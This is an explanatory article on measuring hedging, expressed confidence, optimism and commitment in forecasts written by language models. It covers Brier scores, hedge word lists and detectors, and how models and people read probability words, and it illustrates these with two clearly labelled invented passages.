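# Measuring hedging, epistemic markers and optimism in model-written forecasts

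## What can be measured in a written forecast

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A chat model is a version that converses with people. People ask chat models about the future and get answers mostly in prose. Professional planners have started to use such prose too. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning (preparing for several possible futures without trying to predict which will happen), describes recent studies in which language models draft the scenarios. The drafts read smoothly but are often inconsistent.

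Forecasts written in prose are hard to score. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, anyone can record whether it rains and start scoring the forecaster's predictions. A page about how AI will affect the economy gives the reader an impression of caution or hope, but it is not obvious what to check that impression against.

Many people suspect that chat models qualify every claim they make about the future of AI and then end hopefully. Results from related subjects make this plausible. GPT-4 favours happy endings when it writes fiction, and *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) reports that in mid-2023 ChatGPT would not forecast inflation or unemployment when asked directly. But both results concern old models, and neither concerns forecasts about AI.

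The suspicion also combines several claims that need separate tests. Hedging is the use of words or phrases, such as "may" or "possibly", that weaken a claim or the writer's commitment to it. Expressed confidence is how sure the writer sounds to a reader. Optimism is how positive the tone is, or how good the described events are. Commitment is how far the text makes claims that later events could show to be wrong. These four properties don't fit on a single scale from timid and rosy to bold and gloomy, as two short passages can show.

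### Two invented passages

Both passages are inventions. No model wrote them, and the figures in the second are not anyone's real forecast.

> Passage A (invented): AI agents may transform office work by 2030. Some experts believe that job losses could be significant, although others disagree. It is likely that regulation will struggle to keep pace. Still, with careful choices, society can build a future that benefits everyone.

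> Passage B (invented): By 31 December 2030, AI agents will do most of the bookkeeping at large US firms (75%). Employment of bookkeepers will fall by at least 30% from its 2025 level (60%). Congress will pass no federal law on AI-related layoffs before then (80%). Most displaced bookkeepers will earn less in their next job.

A reader learns much more about the writer's doubts from passage B than from passage A, even though counting hedge words alone would mark A as uncertain and B as certain. A is full of hedges, such as "may", "could", "likely" and "some experts believe", while B has almost none. But B's writer gives the bookkeeping prediction a one in four chance of failing, and the employment prediction two in five. A reader of A can't tell whether "may transform" means a 10% chance or a 90% chance. Some scales turn "likely" into a number, but "may" mostly means that the chance isn't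 zero.

B also sounds more confident, largely because it repeats "will", although 60% doesn't indicate much confidence. The most confident sentence in either passage is probably the last one in B, which has no number. The text doesn't explain why the writer gives odds for three claims but simply asserts the fourth.

A mentions job losses and regulators who can't keep up, so its tone is mixed until the last sentence, which turns optimistic. B is bleak for bookkeepers, though the owner of a firm that pays them might read its first sentence as good news. Optimism can also mean giving good outcomes a higher probability than they deserve, which a writer can do even in dry prose. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests for optimism in the probabilities that models state, using scenarios from everyday life, business, health and similar domains.

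The gap is widest on commitment. What would have to happen for A to be wrong? If office work in 2030 looks just as it does today, its first sentence still stands, because the writer only said "may". The second sentence is true as long as experts disagree. The third depends on what counts as struggling, and the fourth is about what society *can* do, which no outcome would refute. B's employment prediction is different: in early 2031 someone could look up the figures and settle it. (The bookkeeping prediction would need more work first, since people would have to agree which firms are large and how to measure a share of bookkeeping.)

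A writer can change each property while leaving the others roughly the same. B's second sentence, for example, is "Employment of bookkeepers will fall by at least 30% from its 2025 level (60%)". Adding "It seems to us that" to the front raises the hedge count but leaves the prediction and its odds the same. Changing 60% to 95% greatly raises the stated confidence without changing any hedge words. Replacing "fall" with "rise" turns bad news for bookkeepers into good news. Replacing "by at least 30% from its 2025 level" with "substantially" removes the commitment, because two honest judges could look at the same statistics and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

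### What a hedge does

Linguists have argued about hedges for half a century, and some of that argument matters for counting them. George Lakoff, in *Hedges* (1973), used the word for terms "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in categories with blurred edges, which he described using fuzzy sets, to which a thing can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. On his rough scale for American men, someone of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3 and very tall to degree 0.1. "Very" is a hedge in his sense because it changes how tall someone must be for the claim to hold. "Sort of" fits only partial members of a category, so a chicken is sort of a bird, but "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird.

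Lakoff's list of hedges, which he called far from complete, includes "very", "technically" and "in a manner of speaking", but not "may", "could" or "likely", the words most people would look for first in a forecast.

The term later took on a broader meaning. In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (1982), Prince, Frader and Bosk studied how doctors in a large paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another. They divided hedges into approximators, which make the content of a claim vague, and shields, which leave the content alone but weaken the speaker's commitment to it. *Hedging*, a survey essay from the German university Viadrina, illustrates an approximator with "His feet were sort of blue", where the colour is vague but the doctor may be quite sure of it, and a shield with "I think his feet were blue", where the colour is definite but the doctor is not sure.

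The approximators in Passage B ("at least 30%", "most") widen the range of outcomes that would count as a success. Its bracketed percentages serve as shields and are more exact than "I think".

A shield can also attribute the claim to someone else. Gribanova and Gaidukova, in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, apply the same scheme to interviews and political speeches and call this an "attribution shield", as against the "plausibility shield" of phrases like "I think". "Some experts believe that job losses could be significant" is an attribution shield. It reports doubt among experts but not what the writer thinks. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, treat even an ordinary citation as a kind of hedge, because it shifts responsibility for the claim to the cited author. They use "weasel" for a statement that conflicting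 results exist without identifying who found them, and A's anonymous experts fit the same description. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, built a system that checks whether the uncertainty in a sentence belongs to its authors or to an earlier study.

Critics of the division into approximators and shields include Skelton, who thought it held up only in the abstract. The Viadrina essay agrees with him and goes further, arguing that words become hedges only in context, so no clear-cut list of hedges is possible. This is a problem for any method that starts from a list. Counting hedges can still be useful, but the result depends on which words are on the list.

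Ken Hyland interviewed academics and analysed their articles for *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), which gives three reasons why people hedge. Hedges let a writer state an uncertain claim precisely ("X may cause Y" when that is all the evidence supports). They protect the writer's reputation if the claim turns out to be wrong. They also show respect to readers, who might take a flat assertion as an attempt to shut them out of the discussion. Hyland's earlier *Writing without conviction?*, on 26 articles in molecular biology, lists much the same uses: precision, caution and "diplomatic deference" to colleagues. Hyland adds that it is often impossible to say which motive is behind a given hedge.

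Hyland's counts suggest that how much writers hedge depends a good deal on convention. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, he found an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, with 20.0 in marketing and 18.5 in philosophy against 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Some of that spread surely reflects real doubt, since it is harder to run experiments on people than on circuits. In three disciplines, he also found hedges almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks. That gap is harder to attribute to doubt, because his paired examples show similar issues handled cautiously in the article and flatly in the textbook. It arises partly because textbooks deal mostly in settled claims and partly, according to Hyland, because textbook authors don't have to win over sceptical experts.

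The Viadrina essay cites a 1990 study by Holmes, which found that women often used hedges in speech to signal solidarity with the listener rather than to express uncertainty.

So a hedge doesn't always express doubt. A chat model that puts "may" in every sentence could be unsure, or it could be copying the style of the academic papers and newspaper articles it learned from. The motives Hyland describes belong to people who have reputations to protect and colleagues to placate, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything similar. Ningrum and colleagues point out that writers can also express uncertainty without hedging, for instance by describing the limits of a study or saying that its conclusions don't generalise. B's "(60%)" is another example.

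### Calibration and the Brier score

None of the four properties is a fault in itself. Heavy hedging is right when nobody can foresee the outcome, and a hopeful ending is fine if the hopeful thing happens. Judging a text too cautious or too optimistic requires comparing it with what happened, and the usual standard for that comparison is calibration.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the predictions they gave a 70% probability come true, and their other probabilities match outcomes in the same way. If only half of the 70% predictions come true, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single prediction can't show good or bad calibration unless the forecaster gave it 0% or 100%.

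The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures accuracy prediction by prediction. For yes-or-no questions it is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose that B's first and third predictions come true and its second fails:

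| Prediction in passage B | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents do most of the bookkeeping at large US firms | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Employment of bookkeepers falls by at least 30% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Congress passes no federal law on AI-related layoffs | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.0625 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.154. That is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, but it should not be given much weight. If the employment prediction had also come true, the score would have fallen by nearly half, to about 0.088.

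B's fourth sentence gets no score because it has neither a probability nor a date. One could read its flat assertion as a claim of 100% and supply the missing date. The score over all four predictions would then be about 0.116 if the sentence turned out true and about 0.366 if it turned out false, so one careless "will" can make the score much worse. Passage A couldn't be scored even with an agreed number for "likely", because there would be no agreed outcome to compare it with.

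A good Brier score requires more than calibration. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another says 60% on five days, including the three rainy ones, and 0% on the other five. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12, and the forecasts are much more useful for planning. A model could likewise be calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones, and counting its hedges would not show which of these two forecasters it resembles.

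### What researchers have scored so far

Searches of recent preprints found no study that measures these properties in model-written forecasts about AI, though one may exist elsewhere. A related paper, *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), compares the use of hedges and certainty words in written justifications of inflation forecasts. Studies of how well models forecast usually collect a number rather than an essay. For example, prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tell the model to list pros and cons, or to break an event into its parts, and then to answer in the form "Forecast: X%".

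In the closest study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) took one question from a survey of AI researchers and asked 241 models from 33 developers how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers of the 1,321 AI researchers varied far more, with a median of 5% and the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

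Kauk also asked each model for a range that it was 90% confident contained the true probability. At the maximum reasoning setting, which lets a model work longer before answering, the top of that range was 2.7 percentage points higher than at the medium setting, while the best estimate barely moved. So even a model that gives only numbers can express more uncertainty while its best estimate stays almost the same.

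The numbers in this study are exact, but giving them involves little commitment because nobody can score them. The question has no deadline, so there is no date by which a 10% answer could be judged wrong, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to calculate the Brier score. B offers both precise odds and an event that someone can check.

Kauk had the models explain their answers in up to 150 words, and he reports that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. He did not score the explanations for hedging, tone or commitment. The replies are public, so someone else could score them, but a model justifying a number it has just given may write differently from one asked an open question about the future.

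## Counting hedges and other epistemic markers

The simplest way to measure hedging is to write a list of hedges and have a computer count them. Researchers can do the same for boosters, words such as "certainly" or "clearly" that strengthen a claim. Both are epistemic markers, which are any expressions of how sure the writer is, including phrases like "I think". The result is a marker rate, either the number of markers per 1,000 words or the share of sentences that contain one.

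The hard part of counting hedges is deciding which words to list and what to do when a listed word isn't used as a hedge.

### A word list in use

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) has a well-documented list of hedges and boosters. The researchers had four models judge 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models explained each verdict in one paragraph, and the researchers scored how tentative the explanations sounded. Their list has twelve hedges: "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and any word that starts with "seem" or "appear". The seven boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely".

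Their program ignores capital letters and counts words by splitting the text at spaces. It skips explanations of fewer than 20 words, where one marker would swing the rate too far. It matches whole words only, so it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe". For each match it then checks the three words before it. If one of them is a negation ("not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or a contraction such as "isn't"), the program drops the match, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. The final score is

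Net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

In passage A, the invented forecast about office work from the first section, this procedure counts "may", "could" and "likely" as hedges. That is 3 hedges in 42 words, or 71 per 1,000, and 3 of the 4 sentences contain one. The passage has no boosters, so its net stance is −7.1. Passage B, which gives percentages in brackets, has no hedges or boosters and scores 0, since its repeated "will" is on neither list. A text with ten hedges and ten boosters would also score 0, so it is better to report the two counts separately.

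The list also omits attribution shields such as "some experts believe". Counting that phrase raises passage A's total to 4 hedges, or 95 per 1,000 words. The share of hedged sentences stays at 3 in 4, because the sentence with that phrase already contained "could".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quotations in the text because their models rarely quoted anything. Forecasts probably quote more, and caution quoted from a company's press release shouldn't be counted as the forecaster's. Removing everything between quotation marks before counting would prevent most of these errors, but caution that the forecaster paraphrases from a source would still be counted.

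They also checked candidate words against their own material and found that none of 200 sampled uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" was a hedge. About two-thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They excluded "should" as well, because in moral advice it mostly expresses obligation. In a forecast it often expresses a tentative expectation ("prices should fall by 2028"), so anyone using the list for forecasts would have to reconsider excluding it. They warn that their exclusions may not suit other subjects.

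### Different lists, different rates

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) use a much broader list in *CEDAR-GRPO*, which trains small models to find the best explanation for a set of evidence. One of their measures is the number of uncertainty markers in a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer. They count "may", "could" and "likely", but also "I think", "this suggests", "roughly", "somewhat", "often", "typically" and "generally".

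Suppose passage A had a fifth sentence (also invented): "Firms typically take roughly two years to adopt such tools, and often longer." This sentence contains no hedges from the narrow list and three from the broad one.

| Text | What counts as a hedge | Hedges | Words | Per 1,000 words | Sentences hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | Narrow list | 3 | 42 | 71 | 3 of 4 |
| Passage A | Narrow list plus "some experts believe" | 4 | 42 | 95 | 3 of 4 |
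| Passage A with the fifth sentence | Narrow list | 3 | 55 | 55 | 3 of 5 |
| Passage A with the fifth sentence | Words named in the broad list | 6 | 55 | 109 | 4 of 5 |

Passage A has 71 hedges per 1,000 words on both lists. Adding the extra sentence lowers the rate to 55 on the narrow list and raises it to 109 on the broad one, so two researchers could disagree about whether the writer had become more or less cautious without either making a mistake. "Roughly" is an approximator, and whether to count approximators depends on what the researcher wants to know.

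Published rates of hedging can be compared only if they use the same list of markers and account for length in the same way. Salimi and colleagues report the average number of markers per trace without dividing by the number of words. For the one model whose traces they analysed, the average rose from 0.87 before training to 1.37 after it. They interpret the rise as a sign that the model had learned to acknowledge uncertainty, but longer traces with the same rate of hedging would also raise the average. They chose not to reward uncertainty markers during training, because a model could earn the reward by hedging too much.

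The two papers' figures are hard to reconcile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted hedges in reasoning traces and found 3.91 per 100 words in those of Alibaba's QwQ-32B model. Its traces averaged 353 words, so their narrow list produced about 14 hedges per trace, while the broad list in *CEDAR-GRPO* produced about one. The models and tasks differ, but a broader list should produce a higher count. Part of the explanation may be that *CEDAR-GRPO* used a language model to count the markers, and it may have picked out only the most noticeable ones.

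### What a word list gets wrong

Some words on the list don't always express doubt. In "Employers may monitor staff under the new rules", "may" is about permission, and in "early chatbots could answer simple questions", "could" is about ability, but the program counts both as hedges. It also counts the month in "by May 2027", because it ignores capital letters. This hardly affects the counts for text about quarrels between flatmates, but it can inflate them for forecasts, which contain many dates.

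Forecasts also often use "unlikely", which the list leaves out. The program matches only whole words, so it doesn't find "likely" inside "unlikely" and counts "Congress is unlikely to act" as unhedged.

The negation rule causes a few errors of its own. In "growth will not stop but may slow", the word "not" falls within three words of "may", so the program drops a perfectly good hedge. It also drops "likely" from "not likely", although the phrase still gives a less than certain estimate. (It handles "may not" correctly, since the negation comes after the hedge.)

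A hedge can express someone else's uncertainty rather than the writer's. A forecaster might write "the bank's economists think unemployment could double, but they are wrong". The program counts "could" as a hedge and scores the sentence as tentative, although the forecaster sounds sure.

A sentence can also express doubt without using a listed word. "Nobody knows how quickly firms will adopt AI agents" expresses more uncertainty than most sentences with "may", but it scores zero. Ningrum and colleagues describe the same weakness in a 2007 classifier by Medlock and Briscoe, which performed poorly on direct statements that something was unknown.

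These errors matter less when a researcher uses the same list to compare two sets of forecasts and the errors are equally common in both, but they matter more when one set more often uses words that the list miscounts, such as "May" in a deadline. Reading a random sample of matches, and a sample of sentences with no match, would show how serious the problem is.

### Detectors trained on labelled sentences

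One answer to these problems is to have people label hedges in context and train a program on their labels. The BioScope corpus, a collection of biomedical texts with speculation and negation marked by hand, was used for this. In 2010 the organisers of CoNLL, a conference on language processing, ran a competition with texts from BioScope and Wikipedia. The training data had 14,541 biomedical sentences, 18% of them uncertain, and 11,111 Wikipedia sentences, 22% of them uncertain, according to *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012).

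The competition called a marker a "cue" if it expressed uncertainty in its context, and counted a sentence as uncertain if it had at least one cue. The Wikipedia labels included vague attributions such as "some people claim", so "some experts believe" in passage A would count as a cue.

The competition also had a task on scope, meaning the part of a sentence that a cue makes uncertain. A plain count of cues ignores scope. In "AI agents will take over bookkeeping and may also replace auditors", "may" applies only to the claim about auditors, so scoring the whole sentence as hedged would miss the firm prediction about bookkeeping.

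Ningrum and colleagues report that even complicated linguistic features improved the competitors' results very little. Maria Georgescul's system, the best on the Wikipedia part, used the words and short phrases that annotators had marked as cues.

Choi and colleagues rebuilt Georgescul's system to find out whether scientific abstracts about genetically modified crops hedge more than newspaper articles on the subject. The system gave encouraging results on the biomedical and Wikipedia texts it had been built for, but it wasn't accurate enough on the new material to answer the question. Part of the reason may be that some Wikipedia cues, such as "some of schumann's best choral writing", were so specific that they were unlikely to appear in texts about crops.

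Human annotators also had trouble with the new material. Two of them labelled 200 sentences about modified crops, with a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One sentence said that cassava production had increased "more than threefold", and the annotators disagreed about whether "more than" made it uncertain. They would probably also disagree about "at least 30%" in Passage B. If careful readers disagree about such a case, any label a program gives it will be wrong by some readers' standards.

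Forecasts about AI differ from biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, so a detector trained on those texts needs to be tested on forecasts before anyone relies on it. Ningrum and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of texts by hand-writing patterns for scientific articles in several disciplines. Their system reached an accuracy of 0.808, higher than the language models they compared it with. Their test material came from 975 sentences, some of which they had found by searching for known cues, which may have favoured a pattern-based system.

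### Extraction by language model

Researchers can now ask a language model to find the markers. In principle, it can distinguish the month of May from the verb "may", identify whose doubt a sentence reports, and find phrases that nobody thought to list, but it may not do so reliably.

Among these studies, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) has the best check of marker extraction. The paper tests whether models attach a stable level of confidence to each marker. Liu and Cohan split the answers of 13 models into sentences and used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to extract the marker from each sentence and standardize it. They then annotated 300 samples by hand. Judged against these annotations, 97% of the markers Gemini extracted were right (precision of 0.97), and it missed none of the markers the humans had found (recall of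 1.0).

That is a very good result, but the material was easy to label. Liu and Cohan told the answering models to be brief and to use at most one marker per sentence. Forecasts aren't written under those limits, and a sentence like "it seems possible that regulation could slow adoption somewhat" is harder to label. Perfect recall on a small sample also does not rule out misses. If the 300 samples contained 100 markers, the true miss rate could still be around 3%.

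Liu and Cohan's method would also need to change before anyone used it to measure rates of hedging. They discarded sentences with more than one marker, which makes sense for studying markers one at a time but would remove the most heavily hedged sentences from a count.

*CEDAR-GRPO* also used a language model to extract markers. Gemini 3 Flash had to return each excerpt with a reason for counting it, so readers can inspect the decisions. But the researchers did not check its counts against human labels, and they write that human evaluation would strengthen their conclusions.

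A word list produces the same count every time, while a language model's count may change when its developer updates the model or someone rewords the prompt. For model-written forecasts, it would be sensible to report both counts and have people label a few hundred sentences from the forecasts. Where the counts disagree, the human labels can show which one to trust.

### Rates in human and model text

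Hedge rates for models are hard to compare with those for people. QwQ-32B's reasoning traces had 3.91 hedges per 100 words, or about 39 per 1,000, which is more than two and a half times the 14.6 per 1,000 that Hyland found in research articles. But Hyland used a different list of hedges, and a reasoning trace is closer to someone thinking aloud than to a published article. QwQ-32B also hedged the most of the three models whose traces van Nuenen and Sachdeva could read.

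The result depends on which part of a model's output the researcher counts. The same study compared the language of the traces with that of the explanations that followed, and reports a gap of 31% for QwQ-32B and 34% for DeepSeek R1, but only 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most people reading a forecast see only the finished answer, so that is the text to score.

The wording of the request also matters. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote the disputes in the third person, the explanations became more assertive, with net stance rising by 0.82 markers per 1,000 words. A first-person version without the forum's slang raised it by 0.48. Both shifts are small compared with the differences Hyland measured between academic disciplines, but the events described were the same in each version.

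Rates in human writing are not a fixed standard either. Choi and colleagues found uncertainty in 28% of 78 newspaper sentences and 20% of 75 sentences from scientific abstracts, counting only hand-labelled sentences that the two annotators agreed on. The difference wasn't statistically significant. In the CoNLL data, 23% of Wikipedia sentences and 17% of biomedical sentences were uncertain. That difference was significant, but the labelling may explain some of it, because the Wikipedia labels were meant to mark vague attributions.

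A fair comparison needs human and model texts of the same kind, labelled in the same way. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) comes closest to this. It uses 225 argumentative texts, 75 each from human experts, human non-experts and language models. The human texts came from magazines, think tanks and websites such as Medium, and all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the model texts on questions drawn from the expert texts, with a target of 1,500 words.

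A language model labelled the markers in every text, and Bakhshi divided the counts by the number of sentences. This adjusts for the length of the text but not for the length of the sentences. The labels separate "genuine" markers from "performed" ones:

| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Genuine" markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| "Performed" markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |

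The models fall between the two human groups on the "genuine" markers, which include most of the words on an ordinary hedge list, so these figures don't support the idea that models hedge more than people in general. But the models use about twice as many of the markers Bakhshi calls "performed", and the paper's claim is based on that difference.

### Can a count detect performed hesitancy?

Bakhshi uses "performed hesitancy" to mean language that sounds uncertain without identifying what is uncertain. One kind is the stock phrase about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". Another is the mention of conditions or viewpoints that the writer never specifies, as in "it depends on how one defines causation". Genuine markers are supposed to tie the claim to evidence or to a particular degree of likelihood. They include "may" and "probably", phrases like "judging by the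 biopsy results", and verbs such as "suggests".

The habit is familiar to anyone who has read much chatbot prose, but the labels may not capture it. Passage A's "may", "could" and "likely" all fit the definition of genuine markers, and nothing in the passage clearly fits the definition of performed ones, even though its caution is mostly empty. The scheme has no category for percentages, so Passage B's would not count towards its score. The genuine category also includes "certainly" and "clearly", so a high score can come from boosters as well as hedges.

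The paper combines the two densities in a genuine-to-performed ratio:

Ratio = genuine markers per sentence / (performed markers per sentence + 1)

The ratio of genuine to performed markers is misleading because of the 1 added to its denominator. The 1 prevents division by zero, but it is far larger than the densities themselves, so a text needs more than one genuine marker per sentence to get a ratio above 1. A ratio below 1 is supposed to mean that performed markers outnumber genuine ones. The average ratios are 0.267 for experts, 0.217 for models and 0.172 for non-experts, which would mean that all three groups use mostly performed markers, but the table of densities shows the opposite.

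The added 1 also changes the ranking. Dividing the average densities directly gives about 5 genuine markers for each performed one among experts, 3 among non-experts and 2 among models, which moves the models from second place to last. This supports Bakhshi's argument, but it also shows that the published ratio mostly measures how many genuine markers a text has.

A second score, form-meaning divergence, is meant to measure how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its evidence. It multiplies the density of rhetorical devices by the density of performed markers, then divides the result by one plus the density of genuine markers. Models score 0.017 and experts 0.009. Almost all of that gap seems to come from the performed markers, because the models don't use noticeably more rhetoric overall. They write more groups of three (7.1 per text against 3.7) but fewer rhetorical questions (2.3 against 5.6),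 and the two differences nearly cancel out.

The twofold difference in performed markers is therefore the finding to examine. The gap between models and experts is fairly large, at 0.72 standard deviations, but individual texts vary too much for the score to show reliably whether a model or an expert wrote a given one. Bakhshi did not formally check the language model's labels against those of human coders. This is a serious omission, because telling a real qualification from an empty one is much harder than finding the word "may". For example, "it depends on how one defines causation" could be labelled an empty qualification when it may be the central point of a philosopher's essay.

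The prompt is also a problem, because it told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced performed hesitancy, so that ordinary model output would contain more of it. But the prompt could just as easily have increased it, since a model told to show uncertainty about free will might well reply that the matter is complex. Essays written without the instruction would have helped to settle this.

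The same doubt applies to endings that leave the question open, which appeared in 24% of the model texts and 2.7% of the expert texts. Bakhshi suggests that phrases like "remains an open question" are another learned habit, but the models had just been asked to be honest about uncertainty, and some of the questions may really be open.

The study found no significant differences among the four models, which Bakhshi takes as evidence that the pattern is common to language models in general. But the study had only 12 essays from Gemini and 13 from Claude, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

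Above all, the study doesn't show whether a model was unsure when it wrote a given sentence. The paper acknowledges that it measures only surface features of the language. Its counts can show that models use certain phrases more often than people do in essays of this kind. Calling those phrases "performed" is also a claim about whether the model was unsure, which the counts can't support.

The QwQ-32B traces are better evidence that a model can hedge without seriously testing its reasoning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model judge whether each trace contained a strong check, meaning a test of the reasoning that could have changed the verdict. QwQ-32B hedged more than Claude, but only 14% of its traces contained a strong check, against 50% of Claude's. QwQ-32B also took a side early more often (68% of traces against 51%). The judge's distinction between strong and weak checks matched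 human labels only moderately well (79% agreement, kappa 0.58), and the traces concern personal disputes, not forecasts. Even so, comparing hedges with the rest of the text is a more convincing test than sorting them by their wording.

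## Turning words into degrees of confidence

"Congress is almost certain to act" and "Congress is unlikely to act" are nearly opposite forecasts, but each contains one epistemic marker, so counting markers would give them the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to assign a number to each marker. "Almost certain" and "unlikely" are verbal probabilities, words or phrases that express a degree of likelihood, and people have been trying to attach numbers to them for over half a century.

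### How people read probability words

One way to turn words into degrees of confidence is to define each phrase as a range of odds. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, proposed such a scale for intelligence reports in the 1960s, covering a few phrases such as "probable" and "almost certain". A scale like this works if the writer and the reader both follow it. Chat models and their readers haven't agreed on one, so anyone scoring a model's forecasts needs to know how people interpret the words.

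In 1990 Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled the results of 20 studies that had asked people what probabilities they attach to such expressions, covering 52 in all. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) use the pooled averages as a benchmark for language models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They report that people broadly agreed on most expressions but split on "possible", which some placed near 0% and others near 50%. The average for "possible" was about 37%, though probably few people gave an answer close to that.

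People don't treat words with opposite meanings as exact opposites either. In the pooled studies, the average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, rather than the 100% expected of exact opposites. Going by those averages, someone who reads that a bill is "likely to fail" would give it a chance of passing 15 percentage points higher than someone who reads that it is "unlikely to pass".

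According to Petridis and colleagues, a 2012 study by Smithson and others found that people translate negatively worded phrases into numbers less precisely than positively worded ones. Wintle and colleagues found the same in 2019 with a larger sample of the general public, whose readings of negative phrases also followed official guidelines less consistently. Wintle's team attributed this to the difficulty of judging events that don't happen.

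Averages also don't show how much readers differ. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States to read sentences like "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimate the probability from the speaker's point of view, in steps of 5 from 0 to 100. The study used 14 expressions of uncertainty and 60 statements that nobody could check, so that the participants' own knowledge wouldn't affect their estimates.

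On average, the most common answer for an expression made up only 27.6% of responses. One person's answer matched another randomly chosen answer 17.6% of the time. Individuals differed from the group average by 8.9 points on a typical expression. A table that gives "likely" a single value does not show this variation.

Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's readings of these words also changed with who was speaking and how severe the event was. The same word could therefore imply a different degree of confidence in a forecast of mass unemployment than in one about office software.

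People disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses even when they have only three categories to choose from. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three people per language label the epistemic markers in GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. The raters mostly agreed on which markers were weak but disagreed on which were moderate and which were strong.

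### The range that "may" and "could" leave open

Passage A, the invented forecast from the first section, begins "AI agents may transform office work by 2030". Petridis and colleagues didn't test "may" or "could". The nearest word on their list is "possible", the one whose meaning people agree on least.

Suppose a researcher wants a Brier score for the sentence anyway, and judges have agreed on what counts as transforming office work. Using 37%, the human average for "possible", gives a squared error of 0.40 if the transformation happens and 0.14 if it doesn't. Using 51%, the average that language models give the word, gives 0.24 and 0.26. The forecaster's apparent skill then depends on which average the researcher used. It is more honest to score "may" and "could" as a range, perhaps from just above 0 to 60%, and to report that the sentence is too vague for anything narrower.

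### How models read the same words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, ranging from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers on 11 expressions. Three of these have a more or less fixed value ("impossible", "even chance" and "certain"). Three lean towards no ("improbable", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") and four towards yes ("likely", "very likely", "probable" and "almost certain"). The eleventh is "possible". In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100. They defined 0, 50 and 100 because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. In a variant, they also asked for a short explanation. Each model answered both prompts ten times for each expression.

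The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the human values. They tended to rate the other words higher than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Since 51 is close to the higher of the two common human readings, the models' value may reflect only that reading, whereas the human average mixes both.

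The models also treat opposites more symmetrically than people do:

| Pair of words | Sum of people's averages | Sum of models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 98 | 100 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 96 |
| improbable + probable | 84 | 91 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 96 |

The sum for "unlikely" and "likely" is about 11 points higher for models than for people, or roughly 5 points per word. That is less than the 8.9 points by which a typical person in Belem's study differed from the group. Asking a model what "likely" means is therefore no worse than asking one randomly chosen person. Similarly, 7 of the 10 models in Belem's study matched the human consensus better than individual people did. But averaging over many readers cancels out their individual quirks, while averaging over models would not remove a bias that most of them share.

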